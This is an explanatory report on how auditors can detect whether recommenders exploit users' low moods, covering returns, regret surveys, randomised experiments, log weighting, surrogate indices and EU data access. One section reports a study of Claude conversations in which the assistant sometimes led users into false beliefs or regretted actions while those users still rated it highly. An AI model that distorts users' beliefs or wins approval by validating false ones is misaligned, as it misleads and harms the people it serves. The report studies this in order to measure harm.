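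A recommender can change someone's standards without harming them, as when a music service gradually teaches a listener to enjoy jazz. The auditor can judge the result by both the old standard and the new one. The listener wanted music they would enjoy and now has more of it, so the change is good by both standards. A viewer who loses all their friends is worse off by their old standard, even if the new one doesn't count this as a loss. When the two standards disagree, the auditor should report both results.

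### What Claude's users regretted

The best large-scale evidence on this problem comes from chatbots. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", meaning that a user ends up with less accurate beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that don't fit their values. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

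A small language model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as help with computer code, leaving 110,233. A larger model then rated the risk of each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers compared its ratings with a person's on 50 conversations. The two matched 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time.

The most common severe risk was of distorted beliefs, which appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. About 1 in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. More vulnerable users generally had a higher risk of disempowerment, which is relevant to a recommender that responds to low mood.

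One conversation rarely shows what a person did next, so the researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720) and of distorted actions in 0.018% (roughly 270). They found no case of a distorted value judgement in this sample.

To find out what users thought of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues applied the same classification to 563,612 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive.

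| Type of conversation | Share of positive ratings |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe risk of any of the three distortions | Above average |
| User appeared to have adopted a false belief | Above average |
| User acted on Claude's script or advice and regretted it | Well below average |
| User took on Claude's value judgement and later disowned it | Well below average |

Part of this contrast comes from the classification criteria. The model could classify an action or value judgement as distorted only if the user expressed regret or disowned it, so low ratings for these conversations are expected. A false belief counted if the user clearly stated that they now held it. The result for value judgements is also the least reliable, because the researchers found no positive examples when testing that classifier.

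The high ratings for false beliefs matter more for an audit. In one group of about 50 such conversations, users had come to believe, for example, that intelligence agencies were watching them. Some ended relationships or lost money, and most still held the belief. Someone who is convinced that a colleague is spying on them won't regret confronting the colleague. Asking a week later won't help unless something has corrected the belief by then. The hindsight ratings in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment worked because buyers learned whether the product met their requirement.

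A recommender could reduce regret without reducing harm. Suppose a shop sells a useless $60 supplement to 100 low-mood users, and 60 of them later regret it. It then sells the supplement to another 100 with an article claiming that their tiredness comes from a mineral deficiency, and only 10 regret it. Both groups lose the same amount of money, but the second method would look six times better in a regret survey. If the shop trained its recommender to avoid regret, the recommender would learn to show the article.

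The ratings are also limited because users gave them during or soon after the conversation, often before they could know the consequences. Anthropic warns that people who give ratings may not be typical and probably over-report very good and very bad conversations. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. These users had usually asked Claude for advice or agreement, whereas a recommender can show people things they never asked for.

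Timing may explain some of the above-average ratings. About 77% of ratings were positive up to April 2025 and about 83% from May onwards, and risky conversations became more common over the same period. If three-quarters of the risky conversations came from the later months and users rated them like any others, 81.5% of those ratings would be positive. That is above the 79.8% average without any preference for risky conversations. But even if users who adopted false beliefs gave only average ratings, those ratings would still not reveal the harm.

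### Comfort music

If a streaming service plays slow, sad songs when a listener seems low, a regret survey would identify people who felt worse afterwards and some who were only embarrassed about spending an evening with break-up songs. Volunteers would probably report mostly songs that annoyed them. Listeners can't return a song, and few would cancel a subscription because of one playlist.

Questions about mood that evening and the next morning would work best, but they would miss a slow change, such as a listener losing interest in everything except sad music. A regret survey might miss it too, since the listener now likes what they hear.

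### A late-night purchase

Returns of the $60 blanket show which buyers changed their minds and took the trouble to send it back. A survey a few weeks later can reach some of the buyers who kept it. Buyers who volunteer reports can draw attention to a pattern, but more of them will be angry about the purchase than have forgotten it.

A wellbeing questionnaire is very unlikely to detect the effect of buying one blanket. If the app overcharged low-mood buyers, none of the four signals would reliably show it, so the auditor would have to look at the prices.

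### A gambling offer

A betting app sends an offer to users who have just lost money and seem upset. Suppose 100 of them each bet $50, with a 45% chance of winning $50 and a 55% chance of losing their stake. On average, 45 will win and may be delighted, although the group will have lost $500. A survey the next morning would mostly measure whether each user happened to win. A survey after a month would include more of the later losses, but users who believe they are due for a win may still not regret betting.

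Bookmakers don't normally refund losing bets, so there are no refunds to count. Requests to be barred from the app are the closest equivalent to a cancellation, and a rise in them would be a strong warning. People who hide their gambling are unlikely to volunteer reports. Average wellbeing could barely change even if a few people lost their savings, so the auditor should also check the account records for the largest losses. Those records would miss bets on other apps and money borrowed to gamble.

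### A therapy app

If an app offers users extra sessions with a therapy chatbot whenever their mood is low, few regrets and few cancellations could mean that the sessions help, or that users have come to depend on them. Some people will cancel because they feel better. The auditor should act immediately when volunteers report alarming replies, but someone who considers the chatbot their only friend may not want to complain about it.

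Wellbeing is the most important outcome here, provided the comparison is randomised, and gladness is a poor substitute for it. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained conversations with AI (Kirk and colleagues, 2025; Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), neither of which found clear long-term benefits for wellbeing.

Questionnaires can also mislead, because an app that teaches people to notice their feelings might make them report more symptoms even as they cope better. The auditor should also ask about things that depend less on self-perception, such as whether users are sleeping, working and still seeing their friends.

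## Combining the signals in an audit of a mood-contingent policy

Comfort music, late-night purchases, gambling offers and therapy apps each need a different signal, so most audits will have to measure more than one signal in comparable groups of users.

### A randomised audit, step by step

If the company cooperates, the best design is an experiment:

1. The company randomly assigns each user to the mood-aware or the state-blind policy and keeps them on it throughout.
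2. At the start of every session, before the app shows anything, it calculates and saves a mood score. It does this in both groups, but only the mood-aware policy can use the score.
3. The auditor follows every user for the same fixed period, whether or not they buy anything, and records purchases, prices, returns, cancellations, survey answers and wellbeing.
4. The auditor estimates the effect of the mood-aware policy in low-mood sessions and in neutral ones, then compares the two effects.

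The app has to save the mood score before it shows recommendations, because they can change the behavior the score is based on. In the earlier example, 70 of 1,000 low-mood users bought something under the mood-aware policy and 40 did under the state-blind one, a difference of 3 percentage points. Suppose the app instead calculates the score at the end of the session, and comfort goods make people scroll more slowly, which counts as a sign of low mood. Under the mood-aware policy, the app might label another 500 sessions as low although the users felt fine. If 4% of those users buy something, the purchase rate in the "low" group drops from 7% to 6%. The auditor then measures a difference of 2 points and underestimates the effect by a third.

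The policy can also change how often people open the app on a bad evening, so it is safer to use only each user's first low-mood session or to count outcomes per user. Because wellbeing scores describe a person rather than a session, the auditor can compare people who had many low-mood sessions in the month before the experiment with people who had few.

The company must also stop each policy from influencing the other. If blankets sell well in the mood-aware group, they may climb the app's best-seller list, which the state-blind group also sees. The state-blind group would then buy more blankets at midnight, and the difference between the groups would shrink. Retraining the state-blind policy on purchases from both groups could have the same effect.

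The comparison with neutral moods helps show whether the mood signal is responsible. If users lose an average of $1.05 per low-mood session and nothing per neutral one, the mood signal is the likely cause. If they lose $1.05 in both, the mood-aware version probably differs in some other way, such as a pushier layout. The effect in neutral moods doesn't have to be zero, though, because the policy can also use the information that someone feels fine, perhaps by showing them a gym membership.

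Comparing the low-mood effect with the neutral-mood effect adds little uncertainty because most sessions are neutral. If there are nine neutral sessions for every low-mood one, and outcomes vary equally in both, the standard error of the difference is only about 5% larger than that of the low-mood effect alone.

Uğurel and Yabe's ethical objection to withholding recommendations is weaker here, because the state-blind group still gets recommendations. Leaving people on a policy that the auditor suspects of harming them is harder to justify. The company and the auditor should agree beforehand on what would end the experiment early, and have someone independent check every week for large losses and alarming complaints.

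### Why the return rate among buyers misleads

Suppose the experiment records 10,000 low-mood sessions in each group, each from a different user:

| | Mood-aware | State-blind | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 600 | 400 | 200 |
| Returns | 84 | 40 | 44 |
| Returns as a share of purchases | 14% | 10% | 4 points |

A company might report that returns had risen from 10% to 14%, which doesn't sound very serious. But most of the 600 purchases would have happened under either policy. The 200 marginal purchases are the ones that happen under the mood-aware policy and would not have happened under the state-blind one, and they account for the 44 extra returns:

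return rate of marginal purchases = (84 − 40) / (600 − 400) = 22%

The 14% return rate is an average across 200 marginal purchases, of which 22% were returned, and 400 others, of which 10% were returned. Marginal purchases are therefore returned more than twice as often as the rest.

Randomisation makes the two groups of users comparable, but not the two groups of buyers, because the policy changes who buys. Suppose the mood-aware policy led to no extra sales and put off 100 careful shoppers who never return anything. The other 300 buyers would still make 40 returns, so the return rate would rise from 10% to 13% even though the number of returns hadn't changed.

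The 22% figure needs some further assumptions:

- The mood-aware policy doesn't put anyone off buying. If it loses 100 of the original 400 buyers and gains 300 others, the difference is still 200. If the lost buyers would have returned 10% of their purchases, the new ones return 54 of 300, or 18%.
- People who would buy under either policy return things equally often under both. If the mood-aware policy steers them from pillows to blankets and their return rate rises to 15%, they make 60 of the 84 returns. That leaves 24 for the marginal purchases, a rate of 12%.
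- The marginal purchases are additional, and the policy hasn't just brought them forward by a week or two.
- Both groups have the same return rules and the same time to use them.

The 44 extra returns per 10,000 sessions do not depend on the first two assumptions, so the auditor should publish that number next to the 22%.

Even with 20,000 sessions, the 95% interval for the marginal return rate runs from about 11% to 33%. It would be wider if the 10,000 sessions in each group came from 2,000 people with five sessions each, because one person's sessions tend to resemble each other. With a correlation of 0.2 between a person's sessions, 10,000 sessions provide about as much information as 5,600 independent ones. The interval would then run from about 8% to 36%, and the auditor could no longer rule out that marginal purchases are returned as often as other purchases.

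### Adding the survey to the returns

The 22% is not yet enough to show exploitation, because 156 of the 200 extra buyers kept what they bought. To learn about those 156, the auditor can ask everyone in both groups who kept a purchase whether they would still buy it. Suppose everyone answers, and 18 of the 360 people who kept a purchase under the state-blind policy say no, compared with 80 of the 516 under the mood-aware policy. By the same subtraction as before, 62 of the 156 extra buyers who kept their purchase would not still buy it.

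Now suppose the extra purchases were all $60 blankets. In the two endings of the original story, a blanket left its buyer $20 better off or $35 worse off. If sending one back costs $10 in time and postage, the results are:

| Extra buyers | Number | Gain or loss each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned the blanket | 44 | −$10 | −$440 |
| Kept it and would not buy it again | 62 | −$35 | −$2,170 |
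| Kept it and would buy it again | 94 | +$20 | +$1,880 |
| All | 200 | | −$730 |

That makes Δ about −7 cents per low-mood session. Returns alone could not have determined its sign, because the result depends mostly on the people who kept their blankets. If only 48 of them had regretted the purchase, Δ would have been slightly positive.

The dollar values are the weak part of this calculation. If a regretted blanket costs its owner only $10, the total becomes a gain of $820. An auditor should publish the result for a range of values and, instead of guessing, ask buyers how much money they would want back.

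### When the mood score is wrong

A company's mood score will often be wrong. If the auditor sorts sessions by this score, the experiment still correctly estimates the policy's effect on the users it treats as low, but some of those users feel fine. Suppose 70% are really in a low mood and lose an average of $1.00, while the other 30% gain an average of $0.20. The average loss across the whole group is $0.64, which understates the harm to the people who actually felt low.

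Sometimes the auditor has to use a different measure of mood, such as the hour or the answers to a prompt. If its errors are random and the policy's effect depends only on the user's real mood, then

measured difference = true difference × (*p* − *q*)

where the difference is between the effects in low and neutral moods. Here *p* is the share of sessions labelled low in which the user really is low, and *q* is the share of sessions labelled neutral in which the user is actually low. With *p* at 70% and *q* at 10%, a true difference of $1.00 shows up as 60 cents. By the sample-size formula from the wellbeing section, the auditor needs nearly three times as many people to detect it.

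To correct for this, the auditor can ask a random sample of users in both groups how they feel at the start of a session, estimate *p* and *q* from their answers, and divide the measured difference by *p* − *q*. This correction fails if the errors follow a pattern, for instance because slow midnight scrollers are often tired or short of money. The estimate of harm would still be valid for those people, but the policy might be exploiting their tiredness or lack of money more than their mood.

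### Working from logs

A company that refuses to run an experiment may still hand over its logs. The auditor can then try to estimate what would have happened under the state-blind policy by giving more weight to the sessions in which the mood-aware policy happened to do what the state-blind one would have done. This method is called inverse-propensity weighting. The propensity is the probability with which the system showed the item it did. The estimated average outcome under a policy π is

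*V*(π) = (1/*n*) × Σ [π(*a* | *x*) / *e*(*a* | *x*)] × *Y*

The sum runs over all *n* logged sessions. In each session, *x* is the context, *a* is the item the app showed, and *Y* is the later outcome, such as a return or the buyer's gain in dollars. The denominator *e*(*a* | *x*) is the propensity, and π(*a* | *x*) is the probability that policy π would have shown the same item.

Suppose that in 1,000 low-mood sessions the app showed a blanket with 80% probability and a reading lamp with 20%, and that the state-blind policy would have reversed those percentages. On average, users lost $1.00 when they saw the blanket and gained 50 cents when they saw the lamp.

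| | Blanket | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in the log | 800 | 200 |
| Weight | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 |
| Weighted sessions | 200 | 800 |
| Average outcome | −$1.00 | +$0.50 |

The unweighted average for the mood-aware policy is a loss of 70 cents and the weighted average for the state-blind policy is a gain of 20 cents, so the estimate of Δ is −90 cents.

The method fails if the log leaves out something, such as mood, that influenced both what the app showed and the outcome. If the company deletes the mood score before handing over the data, the auditor will compare sad people who saw blankets with cheerful people who saw lamps, and will blame the blankets for the difference in mood.

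The app must also have shown, at least occasionally, every item that the state-blind policy would have shown in the same circumstances. Many recommenders show only the highest-scoring item. If the app always showed the blanket at midnight, the log has no midnight sessions with the lamp, and weighting can't make up for their absence. Showing the lamp only rarely is nearly as bad. With the app showing the lamp 20% of the time, the 1,000 sessions are about as informative as 308 equally weighted ones. At 2%, they would be about as informative as 31.

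Weighting also works badly for outcomes that build up over months, because the auditor has to multiply together the weights from every evening. A user who saw the lamp on ten low evenings in a row would count as 4¹⁰ users, or more than a million. Logs can support conclusions about returns after a single recommendation, but rarely about wellbeing after six months.

If the company has run an experiment on another change to its recommender, the auditor can test the method by trying to reproduce the experiment's result from the weighted logs. If the estimated effect on purchases is wrong, the auditor should not rely on the method's estimates for regret either.

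### Outcomes that haven't happened yet

An auditor who downloads the data too early can miss returns that customers haven't made yet. Suppose the mood-aware policy takes a few weeks to learn what sells, so half of its 600 purchases are less than 30 days old when the auditor downloads the data. The older half has had all 42 of its returns, but the newer half has had only 21 of its eventual 42. The return rate appears to be 10.5%, almost the same as the state-blind policy's 10%. The state-blind policy's purchases are all old enough that their returns have already been made.

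The simplest solution is to count purchases made in the first 60 days and then wait until the last of them can no longer be returned. If there isn't time to wait, the auditor can count only returns made within, say, 14 days of delivery, and leave out anything delivered less than 14 days before the count.

A common cut-off also helps when items have different return windows. If buyers have 60 days to return a blanket and 14 to return a lamp, a policy that sells more blankets will get more returns even if its buyers are no sorrier. But a 14-day cut-off may be too short for someone whose low mood lasted three weeks, so it makes sense to publish the full-window count as well. Refunds and cancellations need the same exit rules in both groups, as the sleep-sounds example showed.

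### Predicting later harm from early measures

Some harms take longer to appear than an auditor can wait. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed the surrogate index for such cases. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, defines it as a prediction of the long-run outcome from short-term measures and other information about the user.

To build one, the auditor first takes data on past users whose long-run welfare *W* is already known, and estimates how it depended on early measures *S* and background characteristics *X*:

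μ(*S*, *X*) = E[*W* | *S*, *X*]

The auditor then applies this formula to the early measures of everyone in the new experiment. The estimated long-run effect is the difference between the two groups' average predictions.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method. First, people must be assigned to the two groups at random, at least after adjusting for their characteristics. Second, early and late outcomes must be related in the same way for past and new users (comparability). Third, once we know someone's early measures and characteristics, knowing which policy they had must not help predict their long-run outcome (surrogacy). Surrogacy is the key assumption because it requires the early measures to capture all of the policy's long-run effect.

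There is some evidence that the method works for revenue. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared predictions with the revenue a company had collected after 18 months. After the first month, estimates from the surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. By contrast, policies optimised directly for revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the company's existing policy. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the method works for welfare.

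Suppose that in the past each extra purchase in a user's first week was associated with a later gain of $20, because people mostly bought things they needed. If the mood-aware policy then produces 200 extra purchases per 10,000 sessions, an index based on purchases predicts a gain of 40 cents per session. But if the extra purchases are all blankets that leave their buyers $35 worse off, the actual result is a loss of 70 cents per session, because the past association between buying something and being better off no longer holds under the policy.

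The index can also be wrong for the historical data it is built from. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) notes that surrogacy fails when something unobserved affects both early and late outcomes. Contented people might shop more and also be happier a year later, even if shopping does nothing for them. The paper warns that predictions can then overestimate the true effect, and that a change may raise short-term engagement overall while lowering long-term retention, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

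Adding early returns and survey answers to *S* makes the method much safer, because they distinguish between buyers whose purchases look identical in the log. They wouldn't help with a policy that persuades people not to regret a bad purchase, as the article about mineral deficiencies does. Whatever goes into the index, the auditor should check it by following a smaller group for the full period.

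*Evaluating for the long term* reports that people in industry sometimes call any short-run result a surrogate index if they use it to estimate a long-run one. The simplest version is the short-run effect on a metric, possibly multiplied by a conversion factor. An auditor told that a policy has a positive surrogate index should therefore ask what the company used to calculate it.

### What simulated users can add

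Outsiders can't randomise a company's users, but they can create accounts, have software operate them, and see what the recommender shows. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026) did this on TikTok in the first week of January 2026, using agents built on a language model.

The audit used 30 new accounts, each run by an agent. On the first day, half the agents searched for phrases that express distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and half searched for help, using phrases such as "depression help". Each agent then scrolled through 40 recommended videos a day, and a language model judged whether each video was about mental health. One type of agent watched the mental health videos for about 32 seconds and skipped the others, another type did the reverse, and a third watched every video for 6 to 8 seconds.

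| Agent's behaviour | Mental-health videos, as a share of recommendations |
|---|---|
| Watched them for longer | About 45% |
| Watched everything briefly | 16–20% |
| Skipped them | 11–13% |

The videos the agents watched mattered far more than their searches, which mainly affected the mix of supportive and potentially harmful videos. Among agents that kept watching mental-health videos, those that had searched for help got more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, while those that had expressed distress got more potentially harmful ones. Every type of agent got some potentially harmful videos.

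The differences between behaviours are persuasive because the researchers controlled everything else about the accounts, although each combination of search and behaviour had only five accounts. The model's labels are less reliable. On a sample of 100 videos, its F1 score, which penalises both missed videos and false alarms, was 77% for mental-health content and about 65% for potentially harmful content.

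Jamie and colleagues also conclude that a single day's searches have a lasting effect on the feed, because mental-health videos kept appearing for agents that showed no further interest. This would matter a great deal for mood targeting, since the feed would still be responding to a bad evening after the user had recovered. But every account made one of these searches, so we can't tell how many such videos TikTok shows to new users who never search for them.

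A similar audit of a shop could run pairs of accounts that are identical except that one scrolls slowly at midnight. If the shop keeps recommending blankets only to that account, its recommendations depend on behaviour associated with low mood. Auditors could quickly repeat the test whenever the shop changed its recommender. The test could not show whether the shop had inferred a mood or just an interest in blankets, and it would have no state-blind policy for comparison.

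Simulated users also can't show whether a real person later regretted anything. A language model will answer a question about regret, but it hasn't spent $60 or slept under the blanket. Simulated hindsight was useful to Liang and colleagues for training a chatbot, but they still needed 200 people to test the result. The TikTok audit recorded which videos the app served in response to a certain pattern of behaviour, but it didn't measure their effect on users. An auditor would have to ask real viewers about that.

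### Who has the records

Even a fully cooperative company may have only part of the evidence:

| Record | Who usually has it |
|---|---|
| Mood score, items shown and their propensities | The platform that makes the recommendation |
| Price, delivery, return or refund | The retailer, or the individual seller on a marketplace |
| Disputed charges, overdrafts and spending elsewhere | Banks, card companies and payment firms |
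| Regret and wellbeing | The user, until someone asks |

Suppose a video app shows someone a blanket on a bad evening, and they buy it by card from a separate shop. The video app records the click, the shop records the return, and the bank records that the account was overdrawn in between, so none of the three can calculate Δ from its own records.

If a user agrees, each company could send that user's records to an independent researcher, with the user's name replaced by the same random code. The researcher should ask for permission before the experiment assigns anyone to a policy, so that the policy can't affect who agrees.

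### Access under the EU's Digital Services Act

In the European Union, researchers can request platform data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. The article applies only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large, which means more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. There were 28 such services at the end of August 2026, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists the online shops AliExpress, Temu, Shein and Zalando among them, and notes that Zalando and Amazon have both appealed after losing court challenges to their designation. Article 40 doesn't cover small shops or the buyer's bank.

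Marsh and Seiling (2026) explain in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that the article treats public and non-public data differently. Since 2023, platforms have had to give eligible researchers access to data that anyone can see on their sites, though public posts are of little use in a mood audit. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing this access. In July 2026 it accepted X's promises to make access free and faster, but Samuel (2026) warns in *X's Data Access Remedies* that researchers can only find out whether X keeps these promises by applying for access.

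The useful records are not public, and the procedure for requesting them opened only in October 2025. Researchers apply to a national regulator for "vetted" status. The conditions in the European Commission's (2025) guidance include belonging to a research institution, being independent of commercial interests, being able to keep the data secure, studying the Act's "systemic risks" and publishing the results free of charge.

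Systemic risks under the Act include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, which could cover a recommender that exploits low moods. An applicant studying unwanted purchases, such as blankets, would find it harder to make the case, but could point out that the Act lists consumer protection among fundamental rights.

If the regulator approves an application, it sends the platform a formal request. According to an account of the Irish procedure on Mondaq, the platform can ask for changes, and the two sides may go to mediation. Ireland's regulator decides most cases because most of the large platforms have their EU base in Ireland.

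This route has produced very little so far. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for social media data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access, as Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*. By mid-September, regulators had still not approved any application for non-public data, according to notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

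One team applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened and received a rejection nearly four months later. According to the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), the application failed five of seven criteria, even though two team members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. Anyone planning an audit around Article 40 should allow for at least one failed attempt.

A successful application could still be very valuable. Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée* reports that vetted researchers may ask for records of what individual users saw and for the results of a platform's tests of its algorithms. If a shop has already tested its recommender with and without a mood signal, an auditor could ask for data on returns in both groups. To do so, the auditor has to know that the test exists. Platforms must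 publish catalogues of their internal data to help researchers find out what they can request, but Bruns's notes describe them as highly superficial so far.

Article 40 gives researchers access to data that a platform already has, but doesn't oblige the platform to run new experiments. Stravato Emes (2026), in *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See*, argues that platform data can show what a system did but not how it affected people. An auditor would still have to run the regret survey and the wellbeing questionnaires separately, and find a way to link the answers to the platform's records.

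The Act also requires very large platforms to offer a recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. This is a poor substitute for the state-blind policy because it ignores the user's purchase history as well as their mood, and the people who choose it are probably more wary of recommendations than other users.

### Reading the signals together

| Signal | Typical delay | Main biases | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
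| Regret surveys | A week to a few months | Few people answer; answers depend on the wording, the date and the person's mood that day | Fix the questions and dates in advance; ask non-buyers too; weight the answers |
| Volunteers' reports | Minutes to days | Volunteers choose themselves, and forget or tire of reporting | Use reports to find patterns; prompt volunteers at random to measure them |
| Returns | Days to weeks | Effort, wrong sizes, changes in who buys and what they buy | Count extra returns per session; compare the same items over the same window |
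| Refunds and cancellations | Days to months | The seller controls the exit, and people forget what they pay for | Same exit for both groups; a one-click reminder; count unused months |
| Wellbeing questionnaires | Weeks to months | Tiny effects, dropout, regression to the mean | Large randomised groups; a baseline score; include everyone, not only buyers |
| Surrogate index | Days, as a forecast | The policy may break the link between early and late outcomes | Include early regret; follow a smaller group to the end |

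An audit has good evidence of exploitation if the mood-aware policy sells more than the state-blind one in low moods, and the extra buyers return or regret their purchases so often that Δ is negative for any plausible dollar values. The evidence is stronger if nothing similar happens in neutral moods and the harm is concentrated in goods that a low mood makes attractive. The audit doesn't need to show a fall in average wellbeing, because few audits could detect the effect of a few small purchases. But a clear rise in wellbeing would be a good reason to recheck the other results.

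Agreement between two signals is stronger evidence when their biases point in opposite directions. Exhausted people return fewer purchases, and people who feel low when a survey arrives may report more regret. If the mood-aware policy increases both returns and regret, neither bias can explain both increases.

Agreement between the signals means less if both have the same accidental cause. Suppose the shop receives a batch of blankets that smell of glue. Returns, complaints and regrets will all rise in the mood-aware group, because the mood-aware policy sold more blankets. Δ really is negative in this case, but the harm will stop when the shop changes supplier. The auditor can detect this by checking whether customers return blankets sold by the state-blind policy just as often.

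Some disagreements between regret and returns also have likely explanations. If regret rises but returns don't, sending things back may be too difficult or expensive. If returns rise but regret doesn't, people may be ordering several sizes. If neither changes, the auditor should still compare prices, because of cases like the $75 blanket.

If the mood-aware policy is responsive, it sells more blankets in low moods, the extra buyers keep them about as often as other buyers do, and two months later most of those extra buyers say they would buy the blanket again. An auditor should write down which patterns would count as responsiveness and which as exploitation before looking at any results.
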